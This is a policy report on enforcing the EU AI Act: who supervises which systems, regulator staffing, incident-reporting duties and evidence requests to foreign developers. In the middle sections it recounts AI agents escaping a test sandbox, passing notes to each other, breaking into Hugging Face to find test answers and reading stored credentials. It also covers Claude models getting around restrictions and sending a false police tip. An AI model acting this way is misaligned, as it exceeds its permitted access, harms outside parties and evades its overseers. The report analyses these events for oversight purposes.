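| A laboratory's credit-scoring tool, built on its own model and used by a bank | The AI Office | The national financial supervisor |
| A start-up's chatbot, built on another company's model and integrated into Reddit | The AI Office | A national authority |

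Assigning complaints about ChatGPT is harder than the table suggests. OpenAI makes both the model and the chatbot, so the AI Office would handle a complaint that ChatGPT fails to tell users they are talking to a machine. But an employer that uses ChatGPT to rank applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination would probably have to go to the national authority, because the system and the model then have different providers.

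Article 75(1) leaves some room for dispute because it refers to a system "developed" by the model's provider, and OpenAI developed ChatGPT, whatever the employer used it for. The AI Office could therefore argue that it keeps the case. But the preamble leaves customers outside the developer's corporate group under national supervision, which supports the opposite reading. If OpenAI sold its own product for ranking applicants, the result would be clearer, with the AI Office supervising OpenAI as provider and the national authority supervising the employer as deployer.

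ChatGPT's designation as a very large search engine gives the AI Office a further basis for supervising OpenAI, but it is unclear how much of the product this covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the Digital Services Act's extra duties will apply to the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Where that function ends rarely matters for the AI Act, because OpenAI also makes the model, but it could matter if one of the exceptions applied. For example, a version of ChatGPT sold for running a power grid would probably stay with a national authority unless it counted as part of the search engine.

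National authorities handle the Dutch recruitment tool even if it uses the model that powers ChatGPT. Businesses do not acquire OpenAI's search-engine status merely by using its programming interface, as PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation* points out. The Dutch and Spanish authorities can both look into the tool, since the company is based in one country and the tool is on sale in the other, and the Act does not make either of them the lead. If the tool's fault comes from the model, only the AI Office can take action against the laboratory for breaking the rules on models.

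If the American laboratory bought the Dutch company, the model and the tool would come from the same undertaking, and supervision of the tool's provider would move to the AI Office in Brussels even though the software had not changed. The AI Office would also supervise the Dutch company if it downloaded a Chinese laboratory's open-weight model and retrained it so extensively that the company became the provider of the modified model as well as the tool.

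The start-up in the last row could have two supervisors for one product. The AI Office is responsible for its chatbot on Reddit, while a national authority is responsible for the same chatbot on a small forum.

### The case for central supervision

The official argument for this arrangement starts from the Commission's existing sole authority over models. If the AI Office already examines a laboratory's model, it can also examine the chatbot built on it, so a second authority doesn't have to learn how the model works. The preamble cites "coherence, clarity and effectiveness" and the wide reach of these systems. For platforms and search engines, it adds that the Commission already supervises them under the Digital Services Act and can coordinate the two sets of rules.

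The lack of ready national authorities probably strengthened the argument. The preamble cites their late establishment as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Uneven enforcement is a further concern. Schrepel (2026), in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and concluded that their enforcement is now a greater challenge for the single market than the rules themselves. CMS likewise expects the large number of authorities to produce conflicting interpretations, at least in the first years.

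The Commission's proposal of November 2025 made an exception only for AI in regulated products. During the negotiations, Parliament and the member states' governments added exceptions for critical infrastructure, police, border and financial bodies, and the courts. This suggests that governments wanted to keep control where the state uses AI or where they already had strong regulators. The final text also requires the AI Office to notify the national authority before taking a system off that country's market.

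There are other objections to the arrangement:

- **Workload.** Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, argued before the law passed that the extra systems would add to the burden on an office already short of staff.
- **Unclear boundaries.** CMS expects difficulties with AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, when the laboratory that made the model also supplies the agent. Such an agent might screen job applicants in the morning and deal with invoices in the afternoon. The AI Office would have to judge it in fields that national regulators know better.
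- **Independence.** Article 70 requires national authorities to act independently and impartially. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with Washington and promotes Europe's own AI industry. A national regulator would face fewer such conflicts in a case against an American laboratory, though some governments also have large technology companies to please.

The promised coordination with the Digital Services Act is also limited, because the preamble lets officials use information from a case under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. A company that expects trouble has little reason to consent, so the Commission might have to ask for the same document twice. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface sees cooperation inside the Commission as the main remaining gap and recommends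 that the two enforcement teams link their risk assessments.

### How the GDPR divides the work

The EU could have followed the model of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which a company with offices in several member states deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country of its main EU establishment. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads many of the largest cases. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, and each national authority can pursue it separately.

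Christoph argues that central enforcement of the AI Act's rules for models avoids the fragmentation that has slowed enforcement of the GDPR. He notes that critics have accused some of the 27 national data-protection authorities of being inconsistent and under-resourced. Under the AI Act, a laboratory that makes its own model and chatbot deals with the AI Office whether it has an office in Dublin, in Paris or nowhere in Europe, so it gains nothing by choosing a country with a friendly or overstretched regulator.

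Under the GDPR, however, other national authorities can object to a reluctant lead authority's draft decision, and a board of all the authorities can overrule it. In 2023, the Irish authority fined Meta €1.2 billion over transfers of personal data to the United States after the board had instructed it to add a fine. The AI Act gives national authorities less influence over the AI Office. They can make a reasoned request for action, and the AI Office must reply within four months. If it declines to act, they cannot take over the case against the provider.

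The AI Act is less centralised than the GDPR for the Dutch recruitment tool, because the Dutch company has no lead authority under the Act. Although the Act gives the world's largest AI developers a single supervisor, a small European company like this one may face separate investigations by authorities in several countries.

### Which countries have named an authority

National authorities are also behind schedule. In April 2026, the European Commission's list included contact points for eight countries: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. The decisions of Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain were not yet final. The list had no entry for France, Germany, the Netherlands or Poland.

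A country with a blank on the list may still have regulators to enforce the Act, since those for medical devices and finance already exist. The gap matters most for products such as the recruitment tool, which had no obvious regulator before. The Commission can open infringement proceedings against a state that missed the August 2025 deadline, but these tend to take years.

Germany has since put the Federal Network Agency, the regulator for telecoms and energy, in charge of market surveillance under an implementing law that came into force on 29 July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. Denmark had still not designated its national supervisor on 6 August, four days after enforcement began, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

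The countries that have made arrangements have chosen different kinds of body:

| Country | Main authority | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Federal Network Agency | Market surveillance of AI systems and a central complaints office; other regulators keep their own sectors |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | The main role under a law of September 2025; the central bank and the securities and insurance regulators also take part |
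| Spain | Spanish Artificial Intelligence Supervision Agency | Under a draft law, most prohibited practices, the transparency duties, and high-risk uses including recruitment, education and credit scoring |
| Ireland | Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, as contact point | Contact with the public and other authorities; a national AI Office was planned for August 2026 |

Spain has a specialised agency, so its staff can concentrate on AI, but according to CMS its full role depended on a bill still in draft. Italy's agency presumably knows more about computer security than about discrimination in hiring. Germany's regulator has long experience with large network companies. The TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*, a statement from the association of German technical inspection companies, welcomed concentrating powers in that regulator but called for it to build up its capacity quickly. The association's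 members test products for a living and would probably gain from stricter enforcement, but the concern is reasonable, since the regulator received its new task only days before enforcement began.

FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape* describes Ireland's plan for a national AI Office. Ireland is less central to the AI Act than to the GDPR, because the EU's own AI Office in Brussels supervises the systems that American laboratories build on their own models. Irish authorities still matter for other systems that companies run from Dublin, and the EU office may need their help with on-site inspections there.

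### National staff and money

Article 70 requires each member state to give its authorities adequate money, equipment and staff. The authorities must have enough permanently available staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety. The Act sets no minimum number of staff or budget. Each government judges whether its own authorities have enough and reports the result to the Commission every two years, starting in August 2025.

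The Commission passes these reports to the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a committee of member-state representatives, which may recommend improvements. Article 70 does not require anyone to publish the figures, so a foreign developer or a complainant cannot easily tell whether an authority has ten AI specialists or none. A government that underfunds its authority therefore faces little public pressure.

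Smaller authorities can get help from the scientific panel, 60 independent experts who support enforcement of the Act. They may have to pay for this help, and the Omnibus ties the fees to what the Commission pays. The panel can help an authority test a difficult system, but it cannot replace the permanent staff who receive complaints and write legally sound decisions.

### Whether the AI Office has enough people

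Published staff figures for the AI Office range from 36 to more than 140, mainly because they count different things. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office employed more than 140 people. Over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, which deals with the most advanced models. Many of the others do different work, such as promoting research and innovation.

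The lowest figure is 36 staff, reported in late July for the unit using the new powers in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In September, The New York Times put the safety unit at about 40, as Uuk notes. The difference might reflect vacancies or different ways of counting. Neither number includes the regulation and compliance unit, which also works on enforcement. The two units together had 71 people in August, according to *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis, 2026), and the Commission expected about 40 more posts across them in 2027.

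Outside estimates of the staff needed are higher. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked for the same number in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Comparing 36 with 160 exaggerates the gap, because the compliance unit also supervises model providers. If the Commission fills all 40 new posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people, or 69% of the recommended minimum, two years or more before the 2030 target.

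That comparison may be too favourable. The recommendation concerned the supervision of models, but the office must now also supervise the laboratories' own systems and AI inside 28 very large services. From December 2027, it must also apply the high-risk rules to many of these systems. The think tanks have an interest in stricter oversight, and they were estimating the needs of an office that had barely begun to enforce anything.

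The AI Office may be unable to fill new posts even when it has the money for them. In March 2026, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described recruitment problems at the office, which then had more than 125 staff and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year. The office had attracted some prominent researchers to its safety unit and recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2025. The new posts for 2027 are contract positions, which may not appeal to engineers who could instead work for the companies they would be supervising.

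The Omnibus does not guarantee funding. Its preamble calls on the Commission to provide enough people and money, but leaves the amounts to the normal EU budget process. The AI Office can recover the cost of an investigation from a company that broke the rules on AI systems, but only after it has paid the investigators. Fines in these cases go into the EU's general budget, so a large penalty would not directly pay for more staff.

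The office nevertheless sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had complained earlier in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. A staff of this size can probably pursue a few large developers at a time, but it will probably have to rely heavily on complaints and companies' own reports to check every chatbot and platform it supervises.

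## Learning of problems through the developer's own monitoring

An authority that knows it has jurisdiction over a case still has to find out that something has gone wrong. Nobody outside the companies involved can see how a recruitment tool ranks thousands of applications, or what a laboratory's models do during internal tests. The AI Act therefore relies on developers to monitor their own products and report serious problems. Authorities hear mostly about faults that a developer looked for, recognised as serious and had a legal duty to report.

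### Who has to tell whom

In the recruitment example, information has to pass between the American laboratory, the Dutch company and the Spanish employer, and any of them can fail to pass it on.

Article 53 requires the laboratory to keep the information it gives the Dutch company about the model up to date, but the Act sets no deadline for announcing a change. The minimum information required is mostly basic facts, such as the model's architecture, input formats and training data, and does not include tests of how the model ranks job applicants. Some laboratories have promised more by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025 that providers may follow to show they meet the Act's duties for models. Signatories agree to answer a downstream provider's requests for further information within 14 days, but the Dutch company has to know what to ask for.

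Under Article 72, the Dutch company must run post-market monitoring, collecting and analysing data on the tool's performance for as long as the tool is in use. The company writes the monitoring plan itself. The original Act required the Commission to set the contents of these plans in a binding act by February 2026. In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, the Commission only has to issue guidance and a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for recruitment tools begin to apply. This change leaves companies freer to decide what to measure.

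The Spanish employer must monitor the tool as the instructions for use describe. If the employer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authority. If it cannot reach the provider, which could easily happen with a small company abroad, it must take over the provider's reporting duty.

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

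- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system reports such an incident to the authority in the member state where it occurred. The report is due as soon as the provider has established that the system caused the incident or probably did, and in any case within a fixed number of days. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must notify the Commission of every incident, even if it takes no action.

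If the laboratory sold its own recruitment tool, it would report to the AI Office instead (Article 75(1a)). The AI Office would pass the information to the authority in the country where the laboratory or its representative is based. If the representative is in Dublin, the Irish authority would receive it, even if all the rejected applicants live in Spain. The Act does not expressly require the AI Office to also tell the Spanish authority.

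Developers of models with systemic risk have a separate duty under Article 55(1)(c). They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible remedies. The Act's definition of a serious incident mentions only AI systems, so it is not obvious how to apply it to a model. The Code helps by listing types of incident and setting a deadline for each:

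| What happened | Provider of a high-risk system (Article 73) | Model developer that signed the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| A "widespread infringement", broadly a breach that harms people in several member states | 2 days | No separate limit |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | No separate limit | 5 days |
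| A death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

A developer that has signed the Code also sends an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, according to Tech Policy Press, and Meta has not. Meta must still report without undue delay, but it has no fixed number of days in which to do so.

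### Which duties bind now

In December 2026, only the duties of model developers have practical effect. The employer's duties wait for the high-risk rules.

Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since August 2026, because the AI Omnibus postponed only part of the chapter on high-risk systems. But the postponed part contains the rules that make a system high-risk. Until those rules apply, probably no provider has to monitor or report under the two articles.

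Some products will stay outside the reporting rules after 2027. If a chatbot gives advice that leads to someone's death, its provider must report the death under Article 73 only if the chatbot is high-risk. The AI Office might still receive a report from the developer of the underlying model, but only if the model has systemic risk.

### A model update that makes the recruitment tool discriminate

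Suppose that in spring 2028 the American laboratory updates the model behind the Dutch company's tool. Before the update, the tool shortlisted 20% of applicants, whatever their background. Afterwards it shortlists only 10% of those with North African names. This would breach EU equality law, so it would count as a serious incident.

On day 0, the laboratory sees nothing wrong. The new version does better on the laboratory's general tests, and the laboratory has no reason to test it on Spanish job applications.

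The Dutch company could catch the fault the same day by running a set of invented applications that differ only in the applicants' names. It will do so only if its monitoring plan includes such a test after every model update, and it may not know that the laboratory has changed the model. Checking real results would be harder, because the company would need data on applicants' ethnic origin. Article 4a, which the AI Omnibus added, lets providers use such sensitive data to detect bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and they must delete it afterwards.

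The employer probably cannot see the fault in its own figures. If it receives 200 applications a month and 12 come from people with North African names, the tool would normally shortlist two or three of them, but only about one after the update. Even a fair tool would shortlist one or none of the 12 in more than a quarter of months, so one such month is weak evidence of a fault. The Dutch company could see the pattern by combining the results of 100 similar employers. Out of 1,200 such applicants, the tool would shortlist about 120 instead of 240.

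Rejected applicants know only that they did not get an interview. They can ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision, but one explanation does not reveal a pattern. Suppose that on day 40 a trade union compares its members' results and writes to the employer. If the employer takes the letter seriously, it stops using the tool on day 41 and tells both the Dutch company and the Spanish authority. If the employer treats the letter as a complaint from disappointed candidates, it might just forward the letter to the Dutch company's customer support desk without telling the authority.

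The Dutch company then investigates and confirms on day 80 that the tool discriminates. Its deadline depends on when it became "aware" of the incident. If the letter made it aware, the 15 days ended on day 56. The company could argue that it knew only of an allegation until day 80, because the Act defines a serious incident by its link to the AI system. But the Act allows companies to file an incomplete report, which suggests that lawmakers wanted them to report before such confirmation. If applicants in Portugal and France were also affected, the fault could be a widespread infringement, and the report might have been due on day 43.

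The laboratory may be the last to find out, since Article 73 does not require the Dutch company to tell it. Meanwhile, other companies' products might have the same fault, perhaps including a credit-scoring tool in Poland. The Commission receives the national authorities' notifications and could connect the cases, but only if someone there notices that both tools run on the same model.

If the Dutch company downloaded an open-weight model, it would choose when to switch to a new version and could keep the old one for comparison. However, the developer would have no record of how anyone used the model, so it could do very little monitoring of its own.

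### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products so that the results would show the models' full abilities. The models, working as agents, were supposed to stay in an isolated environment without direct internet access. They got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them.

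OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, agents begin to leave each other notes in Artifactory, a shared software store |
| 26 May | Agents use a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet; around this time, an internal team sees the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide that the test need not stop |
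| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that someone has taken administrator control of Artifactory and take it offline; testing resumes two days later |
| 8–9 July | Agents find another flaw and reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the activity to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
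| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). These included credentials for the security tool that had raised the June alert.

Almost eight weeks passed between the first successful escape and the discovery on 19 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the problem, so OpenAI does not seem to have hidden it from regulators. In early July, they either did not know about the agents' message board or did not see its significance. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A duty to report what a company knows would have achieved little here until the staff who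 saw the warnings recognised what they meant.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to tell the public. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its statement of 21 July that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity before the two companies' teams made contact. EU officials apparently learned of the incident from public announcements. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reported that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a corporate blog post". His remark does not rule out a confidential report to the AI Office, which would not have to publish it.

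### Whether OpenAI had a duty to report

Two models took part in the intrusion, and the law may treat them differently. The main one was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so Article 55 may not cover the prototype. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's reporting rules may not reach the model that carried out most of the intrusion. According to Uuk, the New York Times likewise described the incident as a murky area for enforcement because the Act generally exempts testing before release.

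OpenAI called only the first model "pre-release", which implies that the second, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market. The exemption for testing before release does not fit a released model well, even during an internal test. The AI Office's best argument that OpenAI had to report is therefore based on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The incident would still have to count as serious. A break-in at a software company does not clearly fit any of the Act's four outcomes, though someone could argue that it seriously harmed property. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits much better, and OpenAI has signed the Code. If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, the five-day limit ended on 25 July. OpenAI published the main facts before then, but in a blog post rather than a report to the AI Office. In any case, the Commission could not fine model providers until 2 August.

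The Act is stricter about some other tests. If the Dutch company tried out an unreleased recruitment tool on real applicants, Article 60 would require it to report any serious incident to the national authority. Lawmakers evidently expected danger from tests that involve the public, but they do not seem to have planned for a model that gets out of a laboratory test on its own.

A bill in the US Congress has a similar gap. Two members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's announcement and cited the break-in as an example. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the bill would require reports of loss-of-control events, but only those "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". That wording would probably exclude the break-in. The draft dates from 13 July, before anyone outside Hugging Face knew of the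 break-in.

### Anthropic's disclosure in October

Anthropic published a similar account on 9 October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Usually Claude had got around a restriction. Anthropic considered the effects minimal, but it stopped giving models live internet access in its internal evaluations.

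In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did no harm. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on the market since 2025, so the exemption for testing before release would be a weak defence. But a false tip that ended up in a spam folder is not a serious incident under the Act. In OpenAI's case, the harm was obvious, but the Act may not cover the model. Regulators would want to know about both cases, but there was no clear legal duty to report either.

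Axios reported that by late August, Anthropic and Meta had said their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release. Models may have only recently become good enough at hacking to do this, or similar events may have happened earlier and the companies found them only when the Hugging Face case prompted them to look. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, which suggests that the reports it had received did not give it a full picture.

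### Other ways for a problem to come to light

The Act has several channels that do not depend on the developer's own report. 高 describes three that the Commission has set up: a complaints tool for the public, a complaints channel for downstream providers, and a tool for whistleblowers.

Under Article 85, any person or company with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article gives the complainant no right to a decision. Complaints work best when the victim can see the problem, for example when a chatbot pretends to be human. The rejected applicants in Spain would have little to put in a complaint until the trade union compared results.

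Downstream providers can complain to the AI Office about a model developer under Article 89. They know the model well and may be the first to notice when an update makes it worse. But a downstream provider that complains has to say which rule it thinks the developer broke and why, usually without seeing the developer's records. It is also accusing a supplier that it depends on.

A developer's employees often know the most about its problems. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), Marcus reproduces a New York Times summary of emails in which two OpenAI employees warned top executives, months before the break-in, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that OpenAI added no security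 measures. If either employee had sent the same warning to the AI Office, the Office might have had a reason to ask questions before July.

Article 87 applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive forbids retaliation, but it takes effect through the laws of the member states. An engineer in San Francisco can use the Commission's reporting tool, but a European law probably could not save that engineer's job. The protection is therefore weakest for the employees who know most about frontier models.

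The scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level. The alert must set out the facts and reasons, and the AI Office may then investigate. The panel can study published models and research, and it can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but it is unlikely to have heard of a prototype that exists only on OpenAI's servers.

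Outside testers can examine a laboratory's models more closely if the laboratory gives them access. OpenAI worked with METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, on an assessment of its models' behaviour, but invited them only after the break-in. They were to publish their own findings, which would give the public a second account of the incident. The Code commits its signatories to using independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, with exceptions, for instance if a developer cannot find qualified ones. Such evaluators test the model they receive and would not normally watch a laboratory's internal network for signs of escape.

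### What medical devices suggest about under-reporting

Public collections of AI incidents cannot show how many incidents companies do not disclose. The AI Incident Database, one of the best known, relies largely on news reports, so an incident that no journalist hears about is unlikely to appear in it.

Medical devices offer a longer record. The US General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated in *Medical Devices* (1986) that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the Food and Drug Administration. The law did not yet oblige hospitals to report, so the figure is better evidence about voluntary reporting than about legal duties.

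A legal duty to report helps, but companies still miss deadlines. American medical device manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or certain malfunctions. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart et al., 2025) examined more than four million reports. About 71% arrived within 30 days and about 9% after more than 180 days, while many of the others had missing or invalid dates. The study could not count problems that manufacturers never reported.

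Under-reporting could be a smaller or larger problem for AI than for medical devices. The provider of an online system can record every use automatically, which the maker of a hip implant cannot. But a patient whose implant fails goes back to a doctor, while a job applicant rejected by a biased tool applies elsewhere. Under-reporting is therefore likely to be worst for discrimination and other harms to fundamental rights.

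### Whether self-reporting can be enough

The practical case for self-reporting is that no regulator could watch all these systems directly. Only the developer has the logs, the test results and the staff who understand them. A company that misleads the AI Office in reply to a request risks a fine. Developers can also be quite open. Within about five weeks, OpenAI published an embarrassing account of its mistakes, including evidence that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. A regulator with a few dozen investigators would have struggled to reconstruct those events itself.

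However, OpenAI's openness came after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public, so it does not show what the company would have disclosed if the agents had harmed no one outside it. A developer that reports a problem risks an investigation and bad publicity. The rules can therefore put it at a disadvantage to a less careful developer that never looked for the problem and has nothing to report, unless authorities also check the quality of the monitoring.

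In November 2026, the think tanks The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain called for such checks in an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, among others. According to Uuk's summary, they argued that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, for example about computing power and test results, and the Commission to follow up its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The organisers campaign for stricter oversight, but they are right that the obligations depend on what developers declare. A laboratory's own calculation of its computing power can decide whether it has to report incidents to the AI Office.

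Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, another organisation that campaigns for strict enforcement, told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident. The office could realistically examine how a handful of laboratories monitor their models.

Such a check would not guarantee early detection. To detect the problem in June, an inspector visiting OpenAI would have had to understand the agents' message board before the company's leaders did. An inspector could more easily have asked who receives security alerts, who can stop a test, and what staff did after the last few alarms. Honest answers might have revealed that one team had seen agents reach the internet in May and that the tests were still running. The records supporting those answers were in the United States, where EU inspectors have no power to enter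 a building.

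## Obtaining evidence from a developer abroad

To get records and explanations from a developer in California, a European authority has to persuade or compel the company to send documents or to let officials connect to its servers from Europe. The AI Act provides increasingly forceful tools for this, one set for models and another for AI systems.

### Informal talks

In its online FAQ, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with model developers as a first tool of choice for the AI Office, and says the office may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient. The office was already holding such talks in the year before it could compel anyone to answer.

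The Act also lets the AI Office open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting documents, access to a model or corrective measures. Before a request for access, the dialogue can cover the developer's internal tests, safeguards and other precautions against systemic risk.

Distance hardly matters in a structured dialogue, because engineers in San Francisco can join a video call. Officials can also learn which records exist and name them in a later request. However, the developer chooses what to show, and Article 101 does not list declining to talk as a ground for a fine. The Commission normally has five years after a breach to impose a fine, and inviting the developer to a dialogue restarts that period, up to a general limit of ten years.

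### Requests for documents about a model

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that a model developer must keep, and any other information it needs to assess whether the developer complies with the Act. For a model with systemic risk, this includes records of safety tests. According to Osborne Clarke's text, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information sought, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

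The developer or its representative in the EU must supply the information. A lawyer may reply on the developer's behalf, but the developer remains responsible for the answer. A Chinese laboratory that needs no representative for its open-weight model has the same duty to answer.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Companies and officials exchange documents digitally and sign them with a certified electronic signature, so developers abroad don't need to send paper copies. The regulation sets no standard number of days for a reply, so the Commission chooses the deadline. A developer can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes.

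### Simple requests and requests by decision

Article 75a distinguishes two kinds of request about AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a laboratory's own chatbot. A company may ignore a "simple request", but any answer it gives must be correct. A request "by decision" is an order, which the company can challenge before the Court of Justice of the European Union. Article 91, which covers models, makes no such distinction.

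| | Simple request about a system | Decision about a system | Article 91 request about a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company answer? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can silence lead to a fine? | No | Yes, and to daily penalty payments | Yes, if intentional or negligent |
| Can a misleading answer lead to a fine? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if intentional or negligent |

The AI Office titled its first requests to model developers "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, whose firm represents such developers in the EU. A developer that ignored one could argue that it took the title to mean that a reply was voluntary, particularly if it also runs a chatbot to which Article 75a applies. The Commission would have the better argument, because under Article 91 the provider "shall supply the information requested", and the title of a request cannot change that duty.

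The Commission may still avoid testing the point. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a second one, after which the company risks a fine, so a model developer that does not answer probably gains some time. A chatbot provider risks nothing by ignoring a simple request until the AI Office follows it with a decision.

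### The first requests, August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Commission did not name the companies. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

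The copyright questions went to all of these companies. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Because these companies were not a random sample, their answers will not show how well developers in general comply.

Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about safety and security. Virkkunen said that not every provider received these, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. According to Euractiv, the Commission wanted to know:

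- how the laboratories protect their models and buildings, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received further requests about the summer's incidents. The two companies had already given the AI Office some documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

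In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk, who cites the news outlet Rapporteur, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor. If those reports are right, investigators may learn less from a developer's logs than before, even when the developer hands over all of them.

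Both companies had replied by early December, and the Commission was assessing their answers. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January, as relayed in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The companies may rely on the Act's exemption for research, but the sources said the incidents could still show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

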